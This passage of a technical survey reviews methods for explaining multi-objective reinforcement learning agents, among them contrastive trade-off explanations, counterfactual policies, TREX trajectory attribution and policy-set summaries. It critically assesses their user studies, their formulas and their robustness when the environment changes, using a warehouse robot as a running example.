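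With more objectives, the range of weights that favors a plan becomes a region. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023) describe a robot with two routes. One passes through a private and a semi-private area and has costs of 3.414 for time, 1 for collisions and 3 for intrusiveness. The other avoids these areas and has costs of 4, 2 and 0. They divide each cost by the worst value on either route and subtract the result from 1, giving scores of (0.147, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The robot takes the intrusive route only when 0.147 times the weight on time plus 0.5 times the weight on collisions exceeds the weight on intrusiveness. With equal weights, it takes the other route. On a large map, nobody could work out such boundaries by hand, so Wohlrab and colleagues rerun the planner with many combinations of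 weights and look for patterns in the plans, partly by clustering them. The scores depend on the worst values among the available routes, so the same weights can express a different trade-off when those values change.

Some reasonable policies are not best under any weights. If the slow ramp's collision cost were 2.9, no other policy would dominate it, but for every w either the fast ramp or the corridor would have a lower total. The policies that weighted sums can select make up the convex coverage set. According to *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, this set is typically much easier to compute than the full Pareto front. An operator who sees only this set would not know that the slow ramp was available.

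### How a planner finds its alternatives

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a method that finds alternatives and puts the comparison into words. Their agent is a planner for a mobile robot that drives through a building. It does not learn by trial and error. Its designers supply the transition probabilities, and it computes a policy that minimises a weighted cost:

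C(s, a) = Σ_i k_i QA_i(s, a)

Each QA_i is a quality attribute, meaning a quantity that people recognise as a concern, such as travel time, expected collisions or intrusiveness. The k_i are preference weights. The expected total of attribute i under policy π is its value for the next step plus the expected total afterwards:

J_i(s) = QA_i(s, π(s)) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) J_i(s′)

The explanation gives the time in minutes and the expected number of collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the explanation gives the number of places at each level of intrusiveness, for example five where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive.

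The planner finds alternatives by improving one attribute at a time and working out how much this worsens the others overall. For each attribute i, it sets a target θ_i below the current value, then solves a second problem that minimises the weighted cost of the other attributes, with a small weight left on attribute i, subject to J_i ≤ θ_i. Because the target is a constraint, this search can also find policies that would not be selected under any weights, such as the slow ramp with a collision cost of 2.9.

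The second problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Its main variables, x_sa, are the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, so every expected cost is a sum, Σ x_sa QA_i(s, a). Binary variables force the policy to choose a single action in each state. Without them, the best solution might choose between two routes at random, which is harder to describe and makes little sense for a trip the robot makes once.

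A target only slightly below the present value may produce an alternative nearly identical to the chosen policy, and a target that is too ambitious may be impossible to meet. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow a soft constraint, under which the attribute must not get worse than it is now and the penalty for missing the target grows with the shortfall.

Suppose the warehouse robot has w = 2, takes the corridor, and looks for an alternative that reduces its time cost from 6 to 4. A hard constraint excludes the slow ramp, which only reduces the time cost to 4.5, and leaves the fast one. Under a soft constraint, the robot picks the slow ramp if the penalty for missing the target by 0.5 is less than 4, the weighted collision cost it saves over the fast ramp. If the target were 2, no alternative would satisfy a hard constraint. Designers have to choose the target and the penalty, though Sukkerd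 and colleagues suggest that a user's question could supply the target.

A template then turns the result into words. For the slow ramp, it would produce something like: "I could reduce the time cost by 1.5 by taking the ramp slowly instead. However, this would increase the collision cost by 1.5. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions." The operator can also use the two amounts to bound the weight w. If the robot won't add 1.5 points of collision cost to save 1.5 points of time cost, w must be at least 1. When an attribute cannot improve, the explanation states that its value is already the best possible.

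### Whether people judge the robot better

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations online. Each participant received preferences expressed as prices, such as one dollar per second of travel. For each of three maps, they judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. On half the maps, the robot had planned with different preferences. Everyone saw the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw a contrastive explanation with one to three alternatives. The researchers removed seven people with invalid answers, leaving 297 answers from 99 participants.

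The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95 per cent interval 2.03 to 7.12). In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues restate this as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which confuses odds with probabilities. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Converting their regression coefficients gives these probabilities for a typical participant and question:

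| Robot's preferences | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Different | 0.44 | 0.75 |

People with explanations were thus about 1.3 times as likely to be right as people without them when the preferences matched, and 1.7 times as likely when they did not. Worryingly, people without an explanation did slightly worse than a coin toss when the robot had the wrong preferences (lower left figure), and they were no less confident than when the preferences matched (p = 0.89).

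The experiment does not establish why the explanations helped. Participants who received them could evaluate each alternative and check whether it beat the robot's plan, while the control group had no alternatives to evaluate. Seeing other plans may have been enough, without the sentence explaining which gains were worth which losses. That would still be useful to an operator, but it would not show that participants understood the robot's reasoning better. The study also did not test explanations under a shift, because nothing in the building changed and the correct answers came from the planner's own model.

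A complete explanation of a policy can be more helpful than a contrastive one. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to use a decision tree to predict an agent's moves in a 20-by-20 maze. A complete tree gave the agent's action everywhere. A contrastive tree gave it only where the agent departed from a simple policy that participants had memorised. Complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive trees or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. The researchers excluded 36 of 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the result applies to people who were fairly good at the task.

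The two studies are compatible because Narayanan and colleagues' contrastive trees made people recall a second policy and combine it with what was on the screen, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues displayed the consequences of both policies. A smaller study of 82 people in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) found that they preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave ample information, but it did not measure how well they understood the agent.

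### When the costs are out of date

Suppose the corridor's true collision cost rises from 1 to 7, as in the earlier oil spill example. Both ramp policies then dominate the corridor, so the only remaining trade-off is between the two ramp speeds.

A robot with w = 2 and the old model still takes the corridor. It expects a total of 8, against 9.5 for the slow ramp, but the corridor's true total is 20. The robot still explains that the slow ramp would save 1.5 points of time but add 1.5 points of collisions. In fact, the slow ramp would save 1.5 points of time and 4.5 points of collisions. Because the explanation describes a trade-off that no longer exists, an operator who wants to avoid collisions will approve the plan. If collisions then occur and the operator raises w, the robot will prefer the corridor even more strongly. Fixing this requires correcting the model and recomputing both the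 policy and its alternatives.

The old costs can also mislead an operator about the robot's preferences. Suppose an engineer updates the model and the robot switches to the slow ramp. An operator still using the old table will conclude that w has fallen to between 0.75 and 1, and that the robot now gives collisions less weight, when w is in fact still 2. Inferring a weight from behaviour requires the costs that the robot itself used.

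With the corridor's true costs of (6, 7), no positive w makes it the best choice. A robot that takes it anyway must be working from different costs, optimising something else, or planning badly. An operator who has measured the new collision rate can therefore rule out a preference between time and collisions as the explanation.

Existing tools give little help when conditions change. *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning* (Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser) notes that most planners are not designed to adapt their attributes, priorities and trade-offs while running. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) observes that contrastive methods mostly compare the states that decisions lead to, and names unexpected events among the causes that such methods could be extended to cover.

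### Alternatives for agents that learn

*Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) uses learned values to find alternatives, because an agent that learned by trial and error has no designer's model to compute them from. The agent has one network that chooses actions and a separate value network for each objective. To sample alternatives, an algorithm raises the required value of one objective by a fixed step, looks for the best result on the others, and repeats until it reaches a limit. It then moves to the next objective, skipping any that an earlier alternative has already improved by a full step.

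The wording follows the same template, which can easily produce a misleading explanation. In an example with a simulated four-legged robot, the chosen policy has a control reward of −5.025, and the explanation presents "decrease the Rctrl to -8.236" as an improvement. In this simulator the control reward is normally the robot's effort with a minus sign, so the alternative would use more effort and be worse on this measure. Zhan and Cao did not test the explanations on users or under changed conditions. The numbers depend on learned values, so they go out of date when the world changes, just as the component values of a single action do.

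Sometimes an operator has to choose between two trained agents. The agents may act differently because they have different priorities or because one is less competent. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate these causes. They run agent A until it reaches a state where agent B would choose a different action. From that state, they let each agent act alone for ten steps, record where it ends up, and return control to A.

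Gajcin and colleagues count a disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions. Both agents must be confident in their choices, they must value the starting state about equally, and after the ten steps each must value its own outcome about as highly as the other values its own. A large gap between those last two values suggests a difference in ability. To measure confidence, they apply a softmax, a formula that turns an agent's action values into shares that sum to 1, and average the two agents' largest shares. This measure depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would make an agent look more confident without changing the best policy.

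Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. A cautious agent slows down and merges behind the other car. They compared this agent with others whose reward put increasing weight on progress.

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious agent | Classed as preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
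| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The classification matched how the cars drove, since the agent with weight 1 merged behind the other car and the remaining three merged in front. Pairs of agents with identical rewards disagreed about 1,800 to 2,900 times, and the method attributed none of these disagreements to preference. It also attributed none to preference when one agent had too little training to learn the task. Seeing two agents act differently is therefore poor evidence that they have different priorities.

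The final explanation is less helpful than the classification behind it. It lists the features of the states where each agent tends to end up. For example, the cautious agent prefers smaller values of x, y, h and v and a larger value of u. The reader has to know that v is speed and work out that the agent is being careful. There was no user study, and the agents drove in the environment where they had trained.

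The method needs both policies, their action values, and a simulator that can return to the same state and play out each choice. Suppose it compares a robot that takes the ramp with one that takes the corridor, and the real corridor now has oil on the floor but the simulated one is still dry. Both robots arrive in simulation and assign high values to their outcomes, so the method may attribute their different routes to preference when the corridor robot is making a mistake. Adding the oil to the simulator does not fully solve the problem, because the method judges each outcome by the robot's own values, which may be wrong in a state it never met in training, such as ending up against a shelf.

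### The smallest change to a policy

A different way to produce an alternative is to start from the agent's policy and change it as little as possible. COUNTERPOL, a method that Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, looks for the smallest change that would bring the average return J to a chosen target. It minimises

|J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

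where π₀ is the original policy and k sets how strongly the method resists change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities depart from the old ones, averaged over the states that the new policy visits.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, starting from a half-trained policy with an average return of about 50. The craft descended slowly for half the distance, then dropped quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, the method produced a steadier descent that ended a little further left, between the flags. With a target of −50, the craft landed even further right. Comparing the three lets a viewer see which habits reduce the agent's reward.

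However, the changes may not be the smallest possible. The divergence term tends to stop the policy from reaching distant targets, so after a fixed number of updates the method replaces π₀ with the current policy and measures change from there. This keeps each stage close to the one before but doesn't penalise the total distance from the original policy. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to trust-region training, a standard way of improving a policy in small steps, so the explanation it produces is a better-trained agent.

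COUNTERPOL measures J by running the policy in an environment. If that environment is the changed one, the result reflects the new conditions, an advantage over methods that rely on old estimates. But COUNTERPOL needs many trials. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, reducing the return from 368 to 250 took an average of 1,340 policy updates, each based on at least ten episodes. A warehouse could not send a robot through oil more than 13,000 times, so its engineers would use a simulator, which would need to model the oil correctly. Deshmukh and colleagues tested COUNTERPOL only in unchanged environments.

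Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose a version that does not need the environment. They replace the return with a behaviour measure m(π), a number that expresses how strongly a policy shows some pattern of action. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that a car does not slow down, taken over a fixed set of observations in which another vehicle is close ahead. The objective becomes

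|m(π) − m\*| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where m\* is the desired level of the behaviour. For the warehouse robot, m could be the probability of taking the ramp at full speed, averaged over a hundred recorded trips with fragile loads, and the operator could ask what would have to change to reduce it from 0.9 to 0.5.

Rachum and colleagues point out that nobody has to run new episodes, because m depends only on the policy's response to stored observations. The divergence must still be averaged over some set of states, so in practice an engineer would need stored states for that term too. They have not implemented the method, but they built a driving simulator and defined a collision measure on six hand-picked observations as a target for others to explain.

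For a frozen policy, m has the same value before and after a spill because its calculation doesn't use a model of the world. For the same reason, the operator cannot use m to tell whether using the ramp less would be an improvement. That depends on the state of the corridor, which the operator would have to find out separately.

The stored observations also limit the answer. If they all show a dry floor, the result describes only how the policy would have to change on dry floors. Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy can develop arbitrary responses to observations it never encounters, so adding pictures of oil may not help. There may also be more than one smallest change. One could keep the robot off the ramp when it carries its heavier loads, and another when its battery is low. The starting point of the search could determine which one the operator sees.

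## Dividing a multi-objective policy into behaviours

Comparing whole policies shows what an agent gains and loses overall, but not which parts of its behaviour are responsible. A warehouse robot with a middling record on both time and collisions might drive at a moderate speed everywhere, or it might drive fast in some places and slowly in others. An operator who wants fewer collisions needs to know which of these the robot does. One way to find out is to divide its behaviour into short stretches and estimate how each kind of stretch affects each objective.

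### Agents that take preferences as input

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, so a policy's return is a list of numbers. The Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto set, and their returns form the Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) notes that most research assumes there is a single objective or that a simple weighted sum is good enough. A designer who trains on a weighted sum has to fix the weights in advance, whereas a Pareto set lets the operator choose a trade-off after training.

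Some algorithms learn a separate policy for each trade-off. Others train one network that takes the preference weights w as input alongside the state, giving a policy π(a | s, w). *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains an agent of this second kind. One test environment is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with one reward for speed and another for saving energy. With a weight of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on energy, the agent earns 1,033 for speed and 2,417 for energy saving. With the weights swapped, it earns 2,442 and 1,741. The agent responds to the weights, but these totals don't show what it does differently.

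### How TREX works

TREX adapts a method from *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh et al., 2023). Deshmukh and colleagues grouped the recorded trajectories an agent had learned from, retrained the agent without one group at a time, and attributed a decision to a group if leaving it out changed the decision. Rajapakse and colleagues apply the same idea to trajectories that a trained agent, which they call the expert, produces at a given preference.

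They first run the expert for 25 episodes of up to 500 steps at each of the preferences (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). The expert takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, which adds some variety. They then cut each episode into 20-step segments that overlap by 5 steps. A full episode yields 33 segments, so each preference yields about 800.

To compare segments, they need to turn each one into a vector. The expert is a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of recent observations, actions and returns. They feed each segment through it and average the outputs of its last block. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into clusters around k central points. To choose k, they use the silhouette score, which for one segment is

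s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other segments in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A segment with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, and one that sits closer to another cluster than to its own scores below zero. The chosen k is the one with the best average.

Next comes the training. A surrogate, here a smaller decision transformer, learns to imitate the expert from all the segments. Further surrogates learn from the same data with one cluster left out. For each objective i, the effect of leaving out cluster c is the relative fall in return:

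ΔRᵢ = (Rᵢ with all clusters − Rᵢ without c) / Rᵢ with all clusters

A positive value means the return fell without the cluster, so the cluster was presumably helping. If one objective gets worse and another gets better, the cluster may be part of how the agent trades them off. Rajapakse and colleagues warn that if both get worse, the surrogate may just have lost good training data.

The formula gives the right sign only when returns are positive. The warehouse robot's rewards are all penalties. If leaving out a cluster halved the robot's time penalty from −6 to −3, ΔR would be +0.5, which looks like a loss. Dividing by the absolute value of the return would correct the sign.

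### HalfCheetah at equal weights

The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah with equal weights on speed and energy saving, where the segments formed three clusters.

| Surrogate's training data | Speed | Energy saving | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 | – |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | 0.488 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | 0.297 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | 0.394 |

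Leaving out cluster 0 raised the speed return by 34 per cent and lowered energy saving by 15 per cent. Leaving out cluster 2 had the opposite effect. This suggests that cluster 0 contains slow movement that uses little energy and cluster 2 contains fast movement that uses more. Rajapakse and colleagues checked this by watching the segments closest to each cluster's centre. The robot took small, slow hops in cluster 0 and long, fast strides in clusters 1 and 2.

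In their discussion, they then reverse the result. They report that leaving out cluster 0 improved energy saving and reduced speed, and conclude that cluster 0 was responsible for the robot's speed. Their table and description of the slow hops both contradict this. Someone who read only the discussion and wanted a faster robot would try to preserve the behaviour that was slowing it down.

Cluster 1 is harder to interpret. Its strides looked fast, but the surrogate trained without it was faster than the one trained on all the data. Cluster 1 may be slower than cluster 2 and have diluted its effect, or the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs. The results do not include repeated runs, so there is no way to tell. Retraining the full surrogate several times would show how much its returns vary by chance, and leaving out a cluster-sized random set of segments would show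 how much of the effect comes from having less data.

The surrogates' returns are another reason to want those controls. At equal weights, the surrogate trained on everything has an average return of 1,955 over the two objectives. Without cluster 0 the average is 2,100, and without cluster 1 it is 2,105. So two of the three clusters lowered the surrogate's return under the agent's own preference weights, even though the researchers kept the version of each surrogate with the best weighted return. If the same is true of the expert, the slow hops are partly a flaw in its policy and not just a result of saving energy.

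An operator could also learn a good deal without training any surrogates. Each segment includes its rewards, so averaging speed and energy use within each cluster would show which behaviour is fast and which uses little energy. Leaving out a cluster can in principle reveal more, such as a slow manoeuvre that sets up a fast stretch later. Comparing the results with the simple averages would show whether it does in practice.

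### Ant and Swimmer

In Ant, a four-legged robot earns one return for distance along the x-axis and another for distance along the y-axis. These objectives conflict less, because a robot that walks diagonally makes progress on both. At equal weights, leaving out cluster 0 lowered the two returns by 14 and 13 per cent, and its segments showed the robot moving diagonally and faster than in the other clusters. Rajapakse and colleagues take this to confirm that the cluster serves both objectives and that the drop was not due to poor data. But poorer data could also explain the drop, since removing the fastest examples would leave any imitator with worse data.

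At (0.25, 0.75), leaving out cluster 0 cut the y-distance from 2,385 to 939. Leaving out cluster 2, in which the robot stood still, changed both returns by less than 1 per cent. This is reassuring, since removing examples of doing nothing should not matter.

Swimmer is a chain of links that moves through fluid, again with rewards for speed and for saving energy. With equal weights on the two rewards, leaving out cluster 0 cut the speed return from 100 to 32 and raised the energy-saving return from 142 to 148. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, leaving out any one cluster changed each return by less than 5 per cent in both Swimmer and HalfCheetah.

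How much these results explain the expert depends on how well the surrogate imitates it. In Ant at equal weights, the surrogate's x-distance is 1,713 and the expert's is 2,066, a gap of 17 per cent, which is larger than every effect of leaving out a cluster at those weights. In Swimmer with a weight of 0.25 on speed, the surrogate's speed return is 36 per cent above the expert's, while leaving out a cluster changes speed by at most 28 per cent. The evidence is stronger in HalfCheetah at equal weights, where the gap on speed is 10 per cent and the effects are 24 to 34 per cent.

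TREX compares surrogates with each other, so an error they share could cancel out, and a gap between surrogate and expert does not necessarily invalidate an effect. But nobody retrained the expert, and if a surrogate swims a third faster than the expert, a behaviour that affects the surrogate may not affect the expert in the same way. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the disparity as a limitation and suggest improving the imitation.

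### The attribution score

To rank clusters by their influence on the trade-off, Rajapakse and colleagues combine the two effects into one score. The formula they print is

|w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₁|

which uses the first objective twice. Taken literally, it would give every cluster a score of zero at equal weights. The second term was presumably meant to be w₂ΔR₂, and the scores for Swimmer and most of those for Ant match that version. The HalfCheetah scores instead match |ΔR₁ − ΔR₂|, with no weights. Two of the Ant scores at equal weights, 0.009 and 0.053, match neither, but they do match the weighted version with the weights 0.25 and 0.75 from the preceding setting.

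These errors make scores from different environments impossible to compare, though they don't change which cluster ranks first at equal weights in HalfCheetah or Ant. For example, cluster 0 in HalfCheetah has a printed score of 0.488, higher than the 0.363 of cluster 0 in Swimmer, but it would score 0.244 with the weights included.

Even the corrected formula can mislead when the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, a cluster whose removal lowers both returns by 20 per cent scores 0.1, although the balance between the objectives has not changed. A cluster whose removal shifts the balance, by lowering the first return by 30 per cent and the second by 10 per cent, scores zero. The highest score in Ant, 0.418, belongs to a cluster whose removal lowered both returns, the pattern the score was supposed to discount. An operator would do better to read the effects on the two returns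 separately.

### Whether clusters are behaviours

An algorithm can always sort segments into clusters, even if the clusters mean nothing to a person. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) names this as a weakness of the method that TREX adapts. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce that method's results. In a small gridworld, they found the three behaviours originally described, such as falling into lava. In Seaquest, a submarine video game, they found one of three, and in HalfCheetah they found none. They had to write the code for HalfCheetah themselves, so their implementation could explain some of the difference.

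Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeated a small study of whether people can recognise the trajectories behind a decision, but they consider the sample too small to support the original claim. Twenty people each saw four trajectories for each of two decisions, and about 72.5 per cent of the time they picked one that the method had identified as responsible. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because two of the four trajectories were correct answers.

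TREX's short segments should help, because a whole trajectory can contain several behaviours. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument for attributing actions to segments. But a fixed length of 20 steps can still cut a behaviour in half. Segments also overlap, so up to 10 of a segment's 20 steps appear in its neighbours too. If those neighbours belong to other clusters, part of the behaviour stays in the training data after its own cluster is removed.

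Rajapakse and colleagues also report that one Ant cluster contains at least two visibly separate groups of segments, which the algorithm, using the silhouette score, did not split. They already knew the numerical results when they watched the segments. A stricter check would be to have people who had not seen the results describe each cluster, then test whether their descriptions predicted which return would fall.

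### Summarising a set of policies

An operator may have to choose among dozens of policies rather than analyse just one. Ranking them by return is not enough to narrow the choice, because policies with similar returns can behave very differently, and a change in conditions can expose the difference.

In the warehouse example, the slow ramp has a time cost of 4.5 and a collision cost of 2.5. Suppose another policy takes the corridor on six trips out of ten and the fast ramp on the other four. Its average costs are 4.8 and 2.4, so neither policy dominates the other and their returns are nearly the same. After the oil spill raises the corridor's collision cost from 1 to 7, the slow-ramp policy still has a collision cost of 2.5, but the mixed policy's rises to 6. Grouping the policies by their returns would not have warned an operator of this difference, but knowing their routes would have shown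 which policy to withdraw.

Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group policies by returns and behaviour together. To describe a policy's behaviour, they run it 50 times and pick out the five states where its choice of action matters most, which they measure as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

with the maximum and minimum taken over the available actions. They then measure how far apart two policies are in their returns and, separately, in their five states. An evolutionary algorithm searches for groupings that keep similar policies together on both measures. Because the two aims conflict, it returns a range of groupings, some tidier in returns and some in behaviour, and the user picks one.

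Osika and colleagues' case study has 12 policies for driving on a simulated highway. All 12 avoided collisions, so the trade-off was between speed and staying in the right-hand lane. When the researchers clustered the policies separately by returns and by behaviour, the agreement between the two groupings was mostly about what chance would predict. Three of the fastest policies had similar returns, but videos showed that two overtook freely while the third hung back from the car in front.

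This description of behaviour records five states but not what the policy did in them, so two policies that act differently in the same critical states can look alike. The distance also compares states position by position, so the same five states in a different order count as different behaviour. Osika and colleagues left user studies for later work, so it is not known whether the groupings help people choose.

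*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces the five states with a summary of the policy's whole behaviour. The method records 50 trajectories from each policy, uses a neural network to turn each trajectory of states and actions into a point, and averages the points. It then searches for pairs of policies with similar returns but very different behaviour. In one test, a submarine trades treasure against time, and the game is designed so that policies with neighbouring returns head in opposite directions. Measures of how well neighbours in returns match neighbours in behaviour were about 0.5 in this game and nearly 1 in a version without this feature.

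Mone and colleagues also tried the method on two simulated robots. For the one-legged Hopper, with 160 policies, the same measures were about 0.95, so most neighbours behaved alike, but the method flagged several pairs that did not. In one pair, the first policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while its neighbour stayed upright and moved smoothly. For HalfCheetah, the researchers could hardly see a difference between the policies they singled out, so a flagged pair is worth inspecting but may not behave noticeably differently.

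### Testing these explanations under a shift

Rajapakse and colleagues did not test TREX under a distribution shift, and nobody has tested either method for summarising sets of policies under one. However, there is evidence that a shift would change what these methods need to explain. In *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) trained multi-objective agents under randomly varied conditions and evaluated them in several versions of each environment. They point out that each version can have its own Pareto front, because a trade-off available on one floor may not exist on another.

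In their Hopper experiments, the agent needed different preference weights in different versions of the environment to perform best on a standard reward, which mainly favours forward movement. On the normal floor, the best weights emphasised speed and the robot leaned forward. On a slippery floor, leaning was dangerous, and the best weights balanced speed against keeping the torso high. The difference between the lunging and upright policies that Mone and colleagues found therefore looks important. The two policies earned similar returns in the environment where they were trained, but the upright one might well cope better with a slippery floor.

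Teoh and colleagues also measured how much of the available range of trade-offs an agent covers. The hypervolume of a set of policies is the volume, above a fixed low point, of all the combinations of returns that at least one policy in the set matches or beats on every objective. After rescaling the objectives, they divided each agent's hypervolume by that of the best known front for the same version of the environment. A score of 1 would mean the agent offers trade-offs as good as the best known. The best algorithm averaged 0.56 in Hopper and 0.28 in HalfCheetah. These experiments did not test explanations.

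Researchers could start testing TREX by making the floor slippery in HalfCheetah and running the saved surrogates on it without retraining them. If the surrogate without cluster 0 is still faster and less economical than the one trained on all the data, that part of the explanation still holds. If long strides now make the robot slip, they may slow it down and waste energy, and leaving out cluster 2 would improve both returns. The old explanation would still describe how the robot moves, but the trade-off between speed and energy would no longer exist.

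The surrogates could also stop resembling the expert once the floor changes, even if they matched it before. To check, the researchers would run the expert on the slippery floor at the same preferences and compare its returns with those of the full surrogate. They would then cut the expert's new trajectories into segments and measure how far each lies from the old cluster centres. The distances matter because k-means assigns every segment to some cluster, however poor the fit. The old explanation would not cover a robot that skids and catches itself, but without the distances its skids might count as slow hops.

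Finally, they would run the whole of TREX again on the new data and compare the two explanations. Clustering and training both involve chance, so some differences would appear even on an unchanged floor. They would need repeated runs on each floor to know how much difference to expect from chance alone. They would also need agents trained for the slippery floor, as in the work of Teoh and colleagues, to see which trade-offs are possible there. Otherwise they might conclude that the expert had to slow down to stay upright when it could have kept its speed.

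Such a test would take a lot of computation. For HalfCheetah, TREX needed 15 surrogates to cover three preferences, so five repetitions on two floors would take 150. More objectives would also make the results harder to interpret, since the five in the warehouse example form ten pairs that could trade off. Rosero (2025), in *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, lists scaling to many objectives among six open questions for the field. Others include how to explain an agent whose preferences change over time, whether explanations can identify the causes of a trade-off, and how to evaluate explanations. For example, researchers often measure an explanation's coverage, but Rosero notes that with several objectives it is unclear whether they should assess coverage of the states and of the objectives separately.

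## Probing behaviour in conditions the agent has not met

Clusters and averages describe only the recordings they come from. If the warehouse robot has never driven on a wet floor, its recorded trips can't show how it behaves on one. To find out, an operator can put the agent into new conditions, real or simulated, and watch what it does. The operator can also start from a surprising action and look for the difference in the state or the world that would have made the agent act as expected.

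### Handing over control in unfamiliar places

People usually learn how an agent behaves by watching clips of it, either chosen at random or showing "critical" moments, when the agent strongly prefers one action. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* that neither kind helps much once conditions change, because a well-trained agent takes nearly the same route every time. Their agent was trained in a gridworld of four rooms and always started in the top-left one. During training it never entered the room where it would later have to start, so no training clip could show its behaviour there.

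Frost and colleagues use a second policy as a guide. The agent begins a normal run, and the program pauses it at a random point. The guide then steers for a fixed number of steps towards places the agent rarely visits. The agent then takes back control while the viewer watches. Placing the agent at a random spot would be simpler, but could put it in a state it could never reach. Without information about the coming conditions, the guide aims to cover all reachable states evenly. Frost and colleagues programmed the guide by hand, which is possible in a gridworld but would be hard in a warehouse.

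In Frost and colleagues' first user task, each participant watched ten clips, then saw the agent start in a room where it usually failed and had to pick its real continuation out of three. One of the false ones came from a policy that always succeeded. Ten people watched each kind of clip, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Those who had watched random training runs were right 4 per cent of the time, and those who had watched critical moments 15 per cent, so the clips had misled them. The researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which would have led them to pick the successful continuation. People who had seen the agent after a detour with the guide were right 36 per cent of the time, which was significantly better than the other groups but hardly better than guessing.

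In the second task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed from various rooms. They scored 63 per cent after watching random clips, 64 after critical ones and 69 after guided ones, but the differences were not significant. The task used two agents, each of which could succeed from only one room. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75 per cent.

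Both tasks tested explanations under a real shift, though a mild one, since only the starting position changed. The method cannot show what happens in states that are unreachable in training, or when every action has new consequences. It can still help when the change is confined to a few places. For example, oil on the ramp could make the warehouse robot skid and end up sideways against the rail. A guide in a dry simulator cannot reproduce the skid, but it can put the robot in that position and show what the robot does next.

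More recent work uses stranger conditions. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) explains a simulated racing car through prototypes, which are stored example states, one for each kind of action. The controller compares the present state with each prototype and acts on the similarities. The paper's contribution is a way to choose the prototypes automatically. In the user study, 25 people saw the prototypes and another 25 saw no explanation. Everyone rated how safely the car would drive in ten familiar scenes, where it drove well, and in ten scenes with new road types and red obstacles, where it failed. The two groups gave similar ratings in the familiar scenes. In the new ones, people who saw prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the others tended to overestimate safety.

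The design leaves some doubt about what the participants had learned. The car failed in every unfamiliar scene, so a person who distrusted anything unlike the prototypes would have done well without being able to tell harmless unfamiliar scenes from dangerous ones. The comparison group also read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations", which may have made them more confident.

### Conditions that lead to each strategy

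Clips leave the viewer to work out a rule, but Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) derived one automatically in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*. Their agent tries to reach a goal and collect three fuel pods on an 8-by-8 board while an adversary chases it.

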